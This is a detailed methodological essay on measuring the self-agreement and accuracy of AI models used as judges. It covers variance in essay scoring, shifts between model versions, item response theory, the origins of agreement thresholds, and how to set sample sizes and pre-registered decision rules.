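| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge-by-essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated call | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Nine of the judges reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three, all Amazon Nova models, needed two. But Sunkavalli's formula for dependability includes only the essay variance and the judge's repeat variance. A judge reaches 0.80 with one call if its repeat variance is no more than a quarter of the essay variance, so its scores for the same essay can have a standard deviation of up to 59 points. A judge could also be 150 points too strict on every essay without lowering its dependability.

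The result changes if the choice of judge counts as a source of error. The variances in the table then give a dependability of 0.60 for one call to one judge, with differences between topics counted as real. Three calls to the same judge raise it only to 0.63, while one call to each of three judges raises it to 0.82. These figures treat the 12 judges as a random sample, which is generous because several are versions of the same model.

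Much of the repeat variance came from the temperature setting. Sunkavalli scored some of the essays again at temperature 0 and found that sampling had caused between 38% and 100% of it, depending on the judge, with one judge becoming completely repeatable. The six cheapest judges had a dependability of 0.90 to 1.00 from a single call at temperature 0. The judges' strictness hardly changed, with average scores moving by at most 9 points.

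Strictness was the largest difference between judges. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points. Their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, 0.50 and 0.53, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. The human scores came from practice websites and may be unreliable, but the gap between the judges doesn't depend on them. On the four sets of English essays, the highest and lowest of the judges' average scores differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of humans exaggerates the contrast, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair.

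Rewording the scoring guide barely changed the ranking of the judges from lenient to strict in Portuguese, where the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.89. The correlation was only 0.56 in English, so how strict a judge is relative to the others there depends partly on the wording.

### Stable scores without matching accuracy

Sunkavalli's standard for accuracy was the typical difference between the two trained raters of the English essays. Even with three calls averaged, the best judge beat that standard on only one of the four sets:

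| English essay set | Best judge's error | Difference between trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

These are root-mean-square errors in each set's own score points, so they are comparable only within a row.

A rough calculation for the Portuguese essays shows why repeats help so little. Sonnet 4.6's average over three calls had a root-mean-square error of 243 points. With the average repeat variance from the table, a single call would have had an error of about 246, so tripling the number of calls removes about 3 points. The model's strictness accounts for 60% of the squared error (189² out of 243²), and repeats would not reduce that part.

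Human scores can correct part of the problem. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each judge's average offset and subtracted it, which lowered the judges' mean error on other essays from 191 to 160 points. The remaining error includes disagreements about particular essays and errors in the human scores. With a pass mark of 600, essays that passed by the human scores but failed by those of Nova Lite, a strict judge, originally made up 56% of all essays. The correction reduced this to 10%, but it raised the share of essays that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

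### Shifts between model versions

The audit also compared newer models with their predecessors on the same Portuguese essays:

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could plausibly explain. They went in different directions, even within the Sonnet line. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 133 points with no change in the students' writing. Each version could still agree closely with itself, so repeated calls to one version would not reveal the problem.

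Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change strictness but not agreement, which would make them hard to notice. All the models ran on one hosted platform, so a shift could come from the model or from the software that serves it. The audit compared named versions, so it doesn't measure how often a provider alters a model without changing its name.

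Scoring a fixed set of essays with both versions is an inexpensive way to check for a shift, and it needs no human scores. With 20 essays, the check would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions required about 100 essays.

### The item response approach

The variance calculations treat scores as evenly spaced. Item response theory, which test designers use to study exam questions, avoids this assumption. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies it to seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama 4 models. The texts replace the students, and different versions of the instruction replace the exam questions.

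Each judge scored every text under the original instruction and three altered versions, at temperature 0. One version contained typos, one had extra line breaks, and one replaced five words with synonyms. These edits are much smaller than the rewordings in JudgeSense. Choi and colleagues regard a full paraphrase as a new instrument that needs its own test.

Their graded response model gives each text a hidden quality θ, which is the same under all four versions. Each version has its own threshold β for every score and its own sharpness α, which determines how cleanly it separates better texts from worse ones. The probability of a score of at least k is:

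> P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

If α is 2, θ is 1 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5, the text has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typo in the instruction raises that threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%. The model can therefore represent a change in scores as an effect of the instruction, with the text's quality held fixed.

Choi and colleagues derive two measures of self-agreement from the fitted model. One of them, C_V, measures prompt consistency. For each version of the prompt, they group the texts by score, calculate the variance of θ within each group, and combine these variances into a single figure. C_V is the standard deviation of the four figures divided by their mean. It is low when a given score covers about the same range of quality under every version.

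Unlike a flip rate, C_V can miss changes in scores. If a typo lowered every score by one point, C_V would be zero because the groups would contain the same texts as before. A single text can also change C_V sharply. Suppose three versions use only the scores 4 and 5, and the fourth also gives a 3 to one text. The published formula divides by the number of scores in use minus one, so the fourth version's figure is only half as large as the others, and C_V rises from 0 to about 0.25. A tester who uses C_V should report the flip rate beside it.

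The other measure, marginal reliability or ρ, resembles dependability. It is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates:

> ρ = variance of estimated θ / (variance of estimated θ + mean uncertainty variance)

A ρ of 0.7 means 30% of the total is uncertainty. Choi and colleagues interpret a low ρ as a fundamental limitation of the judge, but the rating scale can also cause it. For all seven judges, ρ was between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, a yes-or-no question that provides little information about each text. For naturalness, ρ ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale and from 0.91 to 0.95 on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

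No judge met the researchers' cut-offs for both measures on every criterion. The researchers conclude that larger models are consistently less sensitive to the edits when judging text, but their results include clear exceptions. For example, on the coherence of chatbot answers in the HelpSteer-2 dataset, C_V was 0.78 for the largest Qwen 3 model and 0.21 for a much smaller one.

Detailed definitions of the criteria often lowered C_V, but the effect of adding step-by-step reasoning varied. On naturalness, step-by-step reasoning lowered the large Qwen model's C_V from 0.13 to 0.06 and raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.21 to 0.47. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the original prompt printed in the paper gives the naturalness scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 3 in another, while the step-by-step version gives it as 1 to 5 in both. Some of the apparent sensitivity could come from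 this contradiction in the original prompt.

Choi and colleagues also calculated McDonald's omega, an older coefficient that measures how far scores under different versions reflect a common factor. It was high almost everywhere, even where C_V was poor, which they take as a sign that omega misses part of the variation. Both measures can be right, because omega can stay high when the texts keep their order but the range of quality behind each score changes.

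Like dependability, ρ can't detect a bias that all the versions share. The hidden quality θ is whatever the judge responds to consistently, which may not be what humans mean by quality. When the judges rated AI-generated images, ρ was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlations between their scores and human scores were between −0.25 and 0.22.

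## How much self-agreement a use requires

How much an AI judge must agree with itself depends on what people will do with its verdicts, and a tester can calculate the required level for the most common uses. Most studies that name a minimum level of agreement borrow it from an older paper instead.

### Where the usual floors come from

The best-known scale is by Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They label a negative kappa "poor" and divide the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bands: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a statistics text hosted by the University of York, compares this scale with a later version by Altman, who kept the five bands but called the lowest "poor" and the top two "good" and "very good".

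Landis and Koch named ranges of kappa so that they could describe the values in a worked example consistently. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example. In it, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to unlikely. They agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". The York text warns that such scales are little help in interpreting the clinical meaning of an assessment.

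Krippendorff's two values come from content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories and researchers draw conclusions from the counts. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes his 2004 advice that it is customary to require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit for tentative conclusions. He had agreement between different coders in mind. In a paper on software for coding texts, *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff treats one coder's agreement with themselves as the weakest evidence of reliability. Agreement between coders is stronger evidence because it is lowered both by each coder's own inconsistency and by differences between coders. Agreement with a trusted standard is stronger still. An alpha of 0.80 over repeated calls to one judge is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than 0.80 between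 independent coders.

Even in content analysis, researchers choose the minimum agreement they require. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the documentation for the ATLAS.ti software, reproduces a table for planning studies that lists 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900 as alternative minimums.

Studies of AI judges often present these values as general rules. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges of Unstructured Textual Data*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) had five models rate 70 AI-written summaries of survey comments and compared the ratings with human ones. They describe an alpha above 0.80 as strong, 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable and anything lower as low. Every alpha between the humans and a model was 0.60 or less, which is low by this scale, yet they conclude that AI judges are a scalable solution comparable to human raters. They also call a kappa of 0.44 "moderate",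 citing a 1960 paper by Cohen, but the label matches the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977.

### Two recent proposals for AI judges

Choi and colleagues set cut-offs for the two measures they derived from item response theory. Prompt consistency, C_V, should be below 0.10, and marginal reliability, ρ, should be above 0.7. The 0.7 cut-off is a convention from psychological testing. The 0.10 cut-off comes from laboratory assays and clinical epidemiology, where a standard deviation below 10% of the mean counts as high precision. Choi and colleagues add that a standard deviation this small puts at least 75% of assessments within 20% of the mean. But C_V is calculated from four figures, one for each version of the prompt, so this guarantees that at least three of them are within 20% of their mean but doesn't limit how many verdicts change.

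The researchers intended to compare a judge with humans only if it passed these cut-offs, so that instability would not distort the comparison. However, they published the human comparison for every judge on every criterion, including the six image criteria, on which no judge passed. The cut-offs can still help diagnose a faulty prompt or rating scale, but they were not meant to show that a judge is good enough for a particular job.

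Norman and colleagues propose a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" for anyone about to deploy a judge:

1. Report kappa or alpha beside exact match, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Measure test-retest reliability over at least three runs at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one that measures preferences and one with correct answers.
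5. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This list of measurements is sensible, but it sets no minimum for kappa or test-retest reliability. The 0.95 reliability cut-off only triggers the last check, so a judge with a reliability of 0.93 and a bias of 0.15 would not fail any step. Both cut-offs match a prediction the researchers wrote down before testing the newest models, that some judge would have a reliability above 0.95 and a bias above 0.10. The two judges that confirmed it were older models, so the researchers may already have seen their results.

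The bias limit is also lenient. When ties are impossible, position bias cannot exceed half the flip rate, so a bias of 0.10 means the winner changes in at least 20% of pairs. If the published biases are twice their true size, as the flip rates suggest, both of the judges that the last step was based on would pass it.

### The accuracy a use needs

A better floor starts from the number of errors that users can tolerate. Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, each item has one right verdict, and p is the probability that a call returns it. Two independent calls agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives the highest accuracy that a single call can have:

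> highest accuracy = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If repeat agreement is 0.82, the square root of 2 × 0.82 − 1 is 0.8, so accuracy cannot exceed (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 90%. The simpler rule, that the error rate is at least half the flip rate, gives a limit of 91%. The formula's limit is slightly lower because it assumes that both calls have the same chance of being right.

A judge reaches this limit only if it is equally unsure about every item. If it is always right on 64% of items and tosses a coin on the other 36%, its repeat agreement is also 0.82, but its accuracy is only 82%. When all the instability comes from coin-toss items, accuracy cannot exceed repeat agreement. Real judges are probably closer to the coin-toss case, since Yagubyan found most of the variation concentrated in a minority of questions.

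For an option swap, the simpler rule gives the limit. With a flip rate of f, accuracy averaged over both orders is at most 1 − f/2. Working backward from the accuracy that a use requires gives these floors:

| Accuracy needed | Repeat agreement, all items equally uncertain | Repeat agreement, all uncertainty in coin-toss items | Flip rate under an option swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | at least 68% | at least 80% | at most 40% |
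| 90% | at least 82% | at least 90% | at most 20% |
| 95% | at least 90.5% | at least 95% | at most 10% |
| 98% | at least 96.1% | at least 98% | at most 4% |
| 99% | at least 98.0% | at least 99% | at most 2% |

A judge whose self-agreement is below the value in the second column cannot have the required accuracy, however its uncertainty is spread across items. The third column is a more cautious choice if the tester expects the judge to answer a group of items at random.

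A team can use the swap limit to reject a judge before labeling any items. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 38.0%, so its accuracy over both orders could not exceed 81%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a flip rate of 21.9%, which limited its accuracy to 89%. If the team needs 90%, it can reject both. But the limit is a poor estimate of actual accuracy. In the separate agreement runs by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer on 67.6% of items and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 80.4%.

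The repeat limit also doesn't restrict the accuracy of a judge that returns identical text at temperature 0, because its repeat agreement is 1, for which the formula allows accuracy up to 100%. For a judge that takes a majority vote, *a* is the agreement between the majority results when the whole vote is repeated.

### Comparing systems

A team that only wants to know which of two systems is better can accept more unstable verdicts, because changes on individual items partly cancel out. If a judge passes an item with probability p, the variance of one verdict is p(1 − p), which is half the probability that two calls disagree. For n items with an average repeat agreement of a:

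> standard deviation of the pass rate between reruns = √((1 − a) / 2n)

With repeat agreement of 0.90 and 200 items, the standard deviation for a single run is √(0.10/400) = 0.016, or about 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two reruns has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 2.2 points. Unlike the accuracy limit, these figures don't depend on whether the instability is spread evenly or concentrated in a few items.

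The difference between two systems has the same standard deviation of 2.2 points if the judge scores 200 texts from each system once. If one system would lead by 2 points on average over endless reruns, a single run will put the other system ahead almost one time in five. With a lead of 5 points, this happens only about once in 80 runs.

To set a floor, the team can decide on the smallest lead that matters and require it to be at least twice the standard deviation of the noise. For a lead of d, written as a proportion, repeat agreement must be at least 1 − nd²/4:

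| Smallest lead that matters | 200 items per system | 500 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 points | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 5 points | 0.88 | 0.69 | no floor |

A judge can have low noise and still be unable to tell the systems apart. As an extreme example, a judge that tossed a coin on every item would have a small enough rerun error in the last cell.

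The calculation covers only reruns on the same texts. If the team drew a fresh sample of 200 texts, a pass rate of 60% would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Rerun noise at a repeat agreement of 0.90 contributes about a fifth of that variance, so with a perfectly repeatable judge the standard deviation would still be 3.1 points. Once self-agreement is high enough, money is therefore better spent on collecting more texts than on making the judge steadier.

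Flips caused by rewording or reordering may not cancel out. If a new wording turns 10% of passes into fails and never does the reverse, the pass rate falls by a tenth, however many items are tested. A team that compares results across wordings or model versions therefore needs a separate limit on the shift in the pass rate. A shift that affects two systems equally doesn't distort a comparison between them, but the tester has to check that it is equal, because a stricter wording may penalize one system's style more than the other's.

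### Decisions about single cases

When a single verdict decides whether a student passes or a post stays online, averaging over items doesn't help the person affected. One way to set the requirement is to decide how many verdicts may change if the judge is called a second time on every case. If a school accepts changes in at most 2% of cases, repeat agreement must be at least 0.98.

But the people who appeal are mostly those whom the judge failed, and the overall figure can hide how unstable their verdicts are. Half of all changes go from fail to pass, so the share of fails that a second call would overturn is:

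> share of fails overturned = (1 − a) / (2 × fail rate)

The share of fails that a second call would overturn is 1 minus the agreement on "fail", which is two thirds for the lopsided judge in the section on chance correction. If a school wants at most 5% of fails to change on appeal, it needs a judge with a repeat agreement of 0.95 when half of the students fail, 0.98 when a fifth fail, and 0.99 when a tenth fail.

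Scott's pi makes this calculation simpler, because the share of fails overturned equals (1 − pi) × pass rate. The pass rate cannot exceed 1, so requiring a pi of at least 0.95 keeps the share at or below 5% at any pass rate.

No formula can determine what share of decisions can acceptably change when the judge is asked again. A school might allow fewer changes for a final exam than for a practice essay, and a platform might tolerate many if a person reviews every removal. One reasonable reference is how often decisions made under the existing human procedure change on appeal.

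The tester should also measure agreement using the kind of second call that an appeal would involve. A judge at temperature 0 may return the same verdict every time, which would satisfy the floor but give the student no protection, because an appeal that repeated the same call could not succeed. A reworded instruction or a second judge would make the appeal more meaningful, and the floor should then apply to agreement between the original verdict and the new one.

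### When the steadier judge is worse

All of these floors are necessary but not sufficient. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a case in which applying a floor would have meant choosing the worse judge.

The study used 300 answers to 100 questions, all written by GPT-2, a small and very old model. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100. Two models small enough to run on a local computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored each answer three times with the same instruction:

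| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| 95% interval for the correlation | 0.145 to 0.405 | 0.178 to 0.491 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score above the humans' | 23.0 | 9.5 |

A minimum of 95% agreement on exact repeats would have accepted Llama and rejected Qwen. The difference in correlation is weak evidence that Qwen was better, because the intervals overlap widely. The difference in error is much clearer, with intervals of 25.7 to 29.9 points for Llama and 17.0 to 20.5 for Qwen. Much of Llama's error came from consistently scoring too high, which repeated calls cannot reveal. On mathematics questions, Llama's scores were almost uncorrelated with the human scores (0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen).

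Human disagreement is unlikely to explain these results, since the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967. That is remarkably high for scores of this kind and worth checking in another study. Two judges are too few to show that steadier judges are generally worse, but the results do show that a tester should not rank judges by self-agreement once they have met the minimum. Sunkavalli's results for essay judges support the same conclusion, since several judges were highly repeatable but few came close to the accuracy of trained raters.

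Exact matching was also a harsh test for Qwen. On a scale with 101 possible scores, a change from 70 to 71 counts as a failure, and Qwen's three scores for an answer had an average standard deviation of only 0.4 points. For most uses of such a scale, a limit on how much scores can change would make more sense.

### One common floor or a floor for each use?

The best argument for a common floor is that it makes studies comparable. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, complained that content analysts had too many coefficients to know which to choose, and proposed alpha as the standard. A shared minimum would extend the same idea by letting readers see at once whether a judge had passed. It would also prevent a team from setting its requirement at 0.70 after seeing its judge reach 0.72.

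However, the same coefficient has very different consequences in different uses. This table applies the conventional values to a pass/fail judge. The middle columns assume that it passes half of the items:

| Scott's pi | Raw agreement | Highest accuracy | Rerun noise in the pass rate, 200 items | Fails overturned, half of items fail | Fails overturned, a tenth fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 ("substantial") | 80.5% | 89% | 2.2 points | 20% | 35% |
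| 0.667 | 83% | 91% | 2.0 points | 17% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 95% | 1.6 points | 10% | 18% |
| 0.81 ("almost perfect") | 90.5% | 95% | 1.5 points | 10% | 17% |

A judge with "almost perfect" self-agreement would reverse about one fail in six on a second call if a tenth of the items fail. Few schools would accept that reversal rate for a final exam. A minimum pi of 0.80 would be stricter than necessary for a team that wants to detect a 5-point difference between systems over 1,000 balanced items, because a judge with a pi of 0.667 would be more than precise enough. According to a book chapter on benchmarks published by AgreeStat, standards can be expected to vary between fields. They can vary just as much between uses within a field.

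The minimum self-agreement required of a judge should depend on the use, but every study should publish the table of counts and report the same coefficient. Readers can then compare judges without a common minimum and apply their own. If a team writes down its minimum in advance, it is no easier to adjust afterward than a common one.

A conventional threshold is still useful when nobody knows the use in advance. Researchers who publish a dataset labeled by a judge cannot foresee how others will use it, so an alpha of 0.80 is a reasonable default if they also publish the flip rate and the share of each label. When one judge has several known uses, the strictest requirement applies. A company that uses the same judge to compare models and to block individual replies should test it against the minimum for blocking, or use a steadier procedure just for blocking.

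## Fixing the sample size and the decision rule in advance

A minimum agreement score alone doesn't settle whether a judge passes. Suppose a team requires a Scott's pi of 0.70 and gets 0.76 on re-rolls, 0.71 on the option swap and 0.68 on the rewording, with nine unreadable replies. It could average the three results, drop the unreadable replies, decide that the second wording was a poor paraphrase, or report AC1 instead. Each choice can be defended, and the team will find the defense more convincing once it knows that the judge would fail without it. A decision rule is complete if two people applying it separately to the same log must reach the same verdict.

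### What the rule has to settle

The decision rule specifies the coefficient, the floor, the confidence level, the conditions that must pass and how the script handles missing verdicts. A simple convention is to count every missing verdict as a changed verdict when checking whether the judge passes. If one of two calls has no readable verdict, the script fills in the opposite of the other call's verdict. If both are unreadable, it enters one pass and one fail. When checking whether the judge fails, the script fills the gaps with matching verdicts. Missing verdicts then can't help a judge pass or cause it to fail, and every item stays in the table.

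The rule needs three possible outcomes, because a test can be too small to show either that a judge is good enough or that it isn't:

The judge passes if the lower confidence bound is above the floor in every condition, and fails if the upper confidence bound is below the floor in at least one condition. Any other result is undecided.

The team should use the judge only if it passes. The rule must also cover what happens after the other two outcomes, because otherwise a team could repeat the test until the judge passes. A judge exactly at the floor has a 5% chance of passing a single test by luck, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A team that changes the judge after a failure should register a new test with new items and list the earlier attempts in its report.

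### Why the lower bound must clear the floor

The coefficient from a test is an estimate, and another sample of items would give a different one. If a judge's true pi is 0.65, the floor is 0.70 and the test has 100 balanced yes-or-no items, the judge passes about 30% of the time when the estimate only has to reach the floor. It passes about 3% of the time when the one-sided 95% lower bound has to clear the floor. This bound is calculated so that it exceeds the true coefficient in only about 5% of tests.

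Medical studies also set an expected result and a minimum threshold at the planning stage. *ARCHERY*, the protocol for a study of radiotherapy plans made by AI, assumes that clinicians will accept 95% of the plans. It uses about 330 cases for each type of cancer to give at least a 90% chance that the lower confidence limit will exceed 90%. For scores, *Validation and reliability of a guideline appraisal mini-checklist for daily practice use* takes an intraclass correlation of 0.50 as the lowest acceptable value and 0.75 as the expected value.

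Testing kappa against zero takes far fewer cases than testing it against a useful minimum, but it shows much less. *Application of the #Enzian classification for endometriosis on MRI* required only 22 cases by its sample size calculation, because it compared an expected kappa of 0.60 with a kappa of zero. A significant result would show only that the readers agree more than chance would produce, so an AI judge could pass the same kind of test with a kappa far below any useful minimum.

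### Bootstrapping over items

The bootstrap estimates how much a coefficient would vary between samples by drawing new samples from the data. For a self-agreement test, it works as follows:

1. List the items, each with all its verdicts.
2. Draw as many items as the list contains, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. Every item brings all its verdicts along.
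3. Recalculate the coefficient, including chance agreement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and sort the results. The 5th percentile is the lower bound and the 95th percentile is the upper bound.

Resampling individual calls instead of items would break up the pairs that the test compares, and treating all pairs of calls as independent would make the result look too precise. Suppose the earlier judge, which always repeats its verdict on 180 items and chooses at random on 20 others, is called five times per item. That makes ten pairs per item, or 2,000 pairs in total. The judge's repeat agreement of 95% has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points if the script resamples items, but 0.5 points if it treats the 2,000 pairs as independent. The second figure is too low because it ignores that all the disagreement comes from the same 20 items.

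Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated their intervals from 2,000 resamples of items. Their software requires the user to specify the unit to resample. Several items can come from the same source. In JudgeSense, the 250 passage comparisons came from only 50 search topics, and the 250 summaries came from 92 articles. If items from the same source behave alike, the script should resample whole sources. When the researchers did this, no interval widened by more than 0.002. An earlier version of their script inferred the sources from the items' names. It did so incorrectly for two of the four tasks and labelled ordinary item-based intervals as source-based. A tester can avoid the problem by using one item per source document.

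### How many items a balanced test needs

The number of items depends on how far the judge's true coefficient lies above the floor. It also depends on the power, which is the probability that a judge this good will pass. A common approximation is:

> items = ((z for confidence + z for power) × SD / (true value − floor))²
>
> SD = √(agreement × (1 − agreement)) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a one-sided 5% level and 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842, which sum to 2.487. The SD formula comes from Cohen (1960), and NCSS's *Confidence Intervals for Kappa*, a guide to sample-size software, also uses it. With balanced verdicts, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are practically equal, and a true value of 0.80 means 90% raw agreement, so the SD is √(0.9 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.6. A floor of 0.70 is 0.10 below the true value, so the test needs (2.487 × 0.6 / 0.10)² ≈ 223 items.

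This approximation assumes that estimates follow a normal distribution and that chance agreement is known. It also uses the SD at the judge's true value, although estimates vary more for a judge at the floor. The consequences are modest here. With 223 items, the bootstrap bound clears 0.70 if 25 or fewer verdicts change. A judge with a true value of 0.80 manages this about 77% of the time, and a judge exactly at the floor about 6% of the time. A team that must keep false passes to 5% can calculate the bound from the binomial distribution instead. It should then plan with the larger SD at the floor, which raises the requirement to 283 items. The table gives both sizes for other combinations:

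| True coefficient | Floor | Items, simple formula | Items, using the SD at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 1,082 | 1,200 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 223 | 283 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 118 | 184 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 242 | 384 |

Halving the distance to the floor multiplies the number of items needed by more than four. The simple formula is least reliable when it gives a small number of items. With 30 items and a true value of 0.90, the tester would expect only 1.5 flips, too few for a normal approximation.

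These sample sizes are typical for studies of agreement. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* needed at least 314 cases to detect a difference of 0.1 in kappa on a five-level scale, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power.

Some published tables serve a slightly different purpose. *Sample Size Requirements for Interval Estimation of the Kappa Statistic* (Donner and Rotondi, 2010) gives the number of items that puts the expected lower limit at a chosen value. In the example with a floor of 0.70, 98 items would put the expected lower limit at the floor for a judge with a true value of 0.80. But the actual limit would fall below the floor in about half of all tests, and the judge would fail those tests.

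### When three conditions must all pass

When passing any one of several tests is enough, a team usually has to make each test stricter, because every extra test is another chance to pass by luck. For example, if a judge could pass by clearing the floor on re-rolls, on the option swap or on the rewording, a judge exactly at the floor in all three would have a 14% chance of passing, assuming the tests are independent.

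If the judge must pass all three tests, no correction for multiple testing is needed. A judge that should fail is at or below the floor in at least one condition. It can pass overall only if it passes that condition's test by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other two tests can only make a false pass less likely.

Requiring every test to succeed lowers power. Three independent tests with 80% power each will all succeed only 0.8³ = 51% of the time. For 80% overall power, each test needs a power of 0.8^(1/3), or 92.8%. The corresponding z value is 1.463, so the simple formula gives ((1.645 + 1.463) × 0.6 / 0.10)² = 348 items. Using the SD at the floor instead of 0.6 gives 422 items.

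The three tests are not independent, because they share the baseline call and the same close items. They usually pass or fail together, so 348 items is probably slightly more than necessary. A team that doesn't want to rely on that tendency can use 357. By the same approximation, a good judge then fails each test at most 6.7% of the time, so its chance of failing one or more is at most 20%, however the tests are related.

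The calculation assumes a true value of 0.80 in every condition, but rewording often lowers agreement more than repeating the same call does. If the true value under rewording is 0.75, the judge has about a 41% chance of passing in that condition with 348 items. The tester should plan for the condition where the judge is likely to do worst.

### Lopsided verdicts and tests without flips

A judge that gives one label most of the time needs many more items for the same floor:

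| Share of the commoner label | Raw agreement at a pi of 0.80 | Items for 80% power, floor 0.70 | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 223 | 22 |
| 70% | 91.6% | 270 | 23 |
| 80% | 93.6% | 362 | 23 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 663 | 24 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 1,277 | 24 |

The increase occurs because every row requires 22 to 24 expected flips (last column), and flips become rarer as the labels become more lopsided. NCSS shows the same effect when the sample size is chosen to give an interval of a set width. For a kappa of 0.6 and an interval 0.10 wide, the number of items rises from 984 to 4,672 as chance agreement goes from 50% to 87.5%. With two labels, 87.5% corresponds to a judge that passes about 93% of items. Anyone using software for this calculation should therefore enter a realistic label share. The example in *Sample Size Estimation Functions for Studies of Interobserver Agreement*,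 the documentation of an R package on CRAN, includes the trait's prevalence.

The bootstrap also works poorly when a label is rare. If only three items ever receive a "fail", about 5% of the resamples will contain none of them, and pi is undefined in those resamples. The rule set in advance should count those resamples as below the floor. Enriching the sample with items that should fail is a better solution.

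If no verdict changes, as can easily happen on re-rolls at temperature 0, the bootstrap gives a lower bound of exactly 1 on agreement, because every resample also has perfect agreement. But a judge with a small flip rate f still has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of showing no flips in n items. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so the upper bound on the flip rate is about 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 items. To show that repeat agreement is at least 0.99, a tester needs about 300 items without a flip.

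Dividing this bound by chance disagreement and subtracting the result from 1 gives a lower bound on pi. With 200 balanced items, pi is at least 1 − 0.015/0.5 = 0.97. If the judge passes 195 of the 200 items, chance disagreement is only 0.049 and the lower bound falls to 0.69. That judge would not meet a required minimum of 0.70, even though it never changed a verdict.

### What three studies fixed beforehand

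The timing of a threshold determines how much a result that meets it can prove. Three of the 2026 studies disclose when they made their decisions:

| Study | Decision | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Main measure, its calculation, intervals based on items | Before the main run |
| | Interpret a result only if repeat agreement is at least 0.90 | After a pilot that they discarded |
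| | Treat a loss below 0.02 as negligible | After the first judge's results |
| Norman and colleagues | Seven predictions | After five of seven phases, before testing the newest models |
| Sunkavalli | Hypotheses, decision rules, exclusions | Before collection, with one amendment after a pilot of 30 essays |

Bellibatlu and colleagues can claim that they did not choose their measure to suit the results, because before the main run they had sent only five rows per task to three judges, to check the software. But the decision rule they fixed at that point was that an effect exists if its interval excludes zero, and the expected loss from rewording is almost never exactly zero. Their more useful claim, that the loss on coherence and factuality is large enough to matter, depends on the 0.02 threshold, which they set after seeing the first judge's results. They accurately call this threshold "declared"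 rather than pre-registered. Repeating the test without that judge would show whether the claim holds for the judges whose results they had not yet seen.

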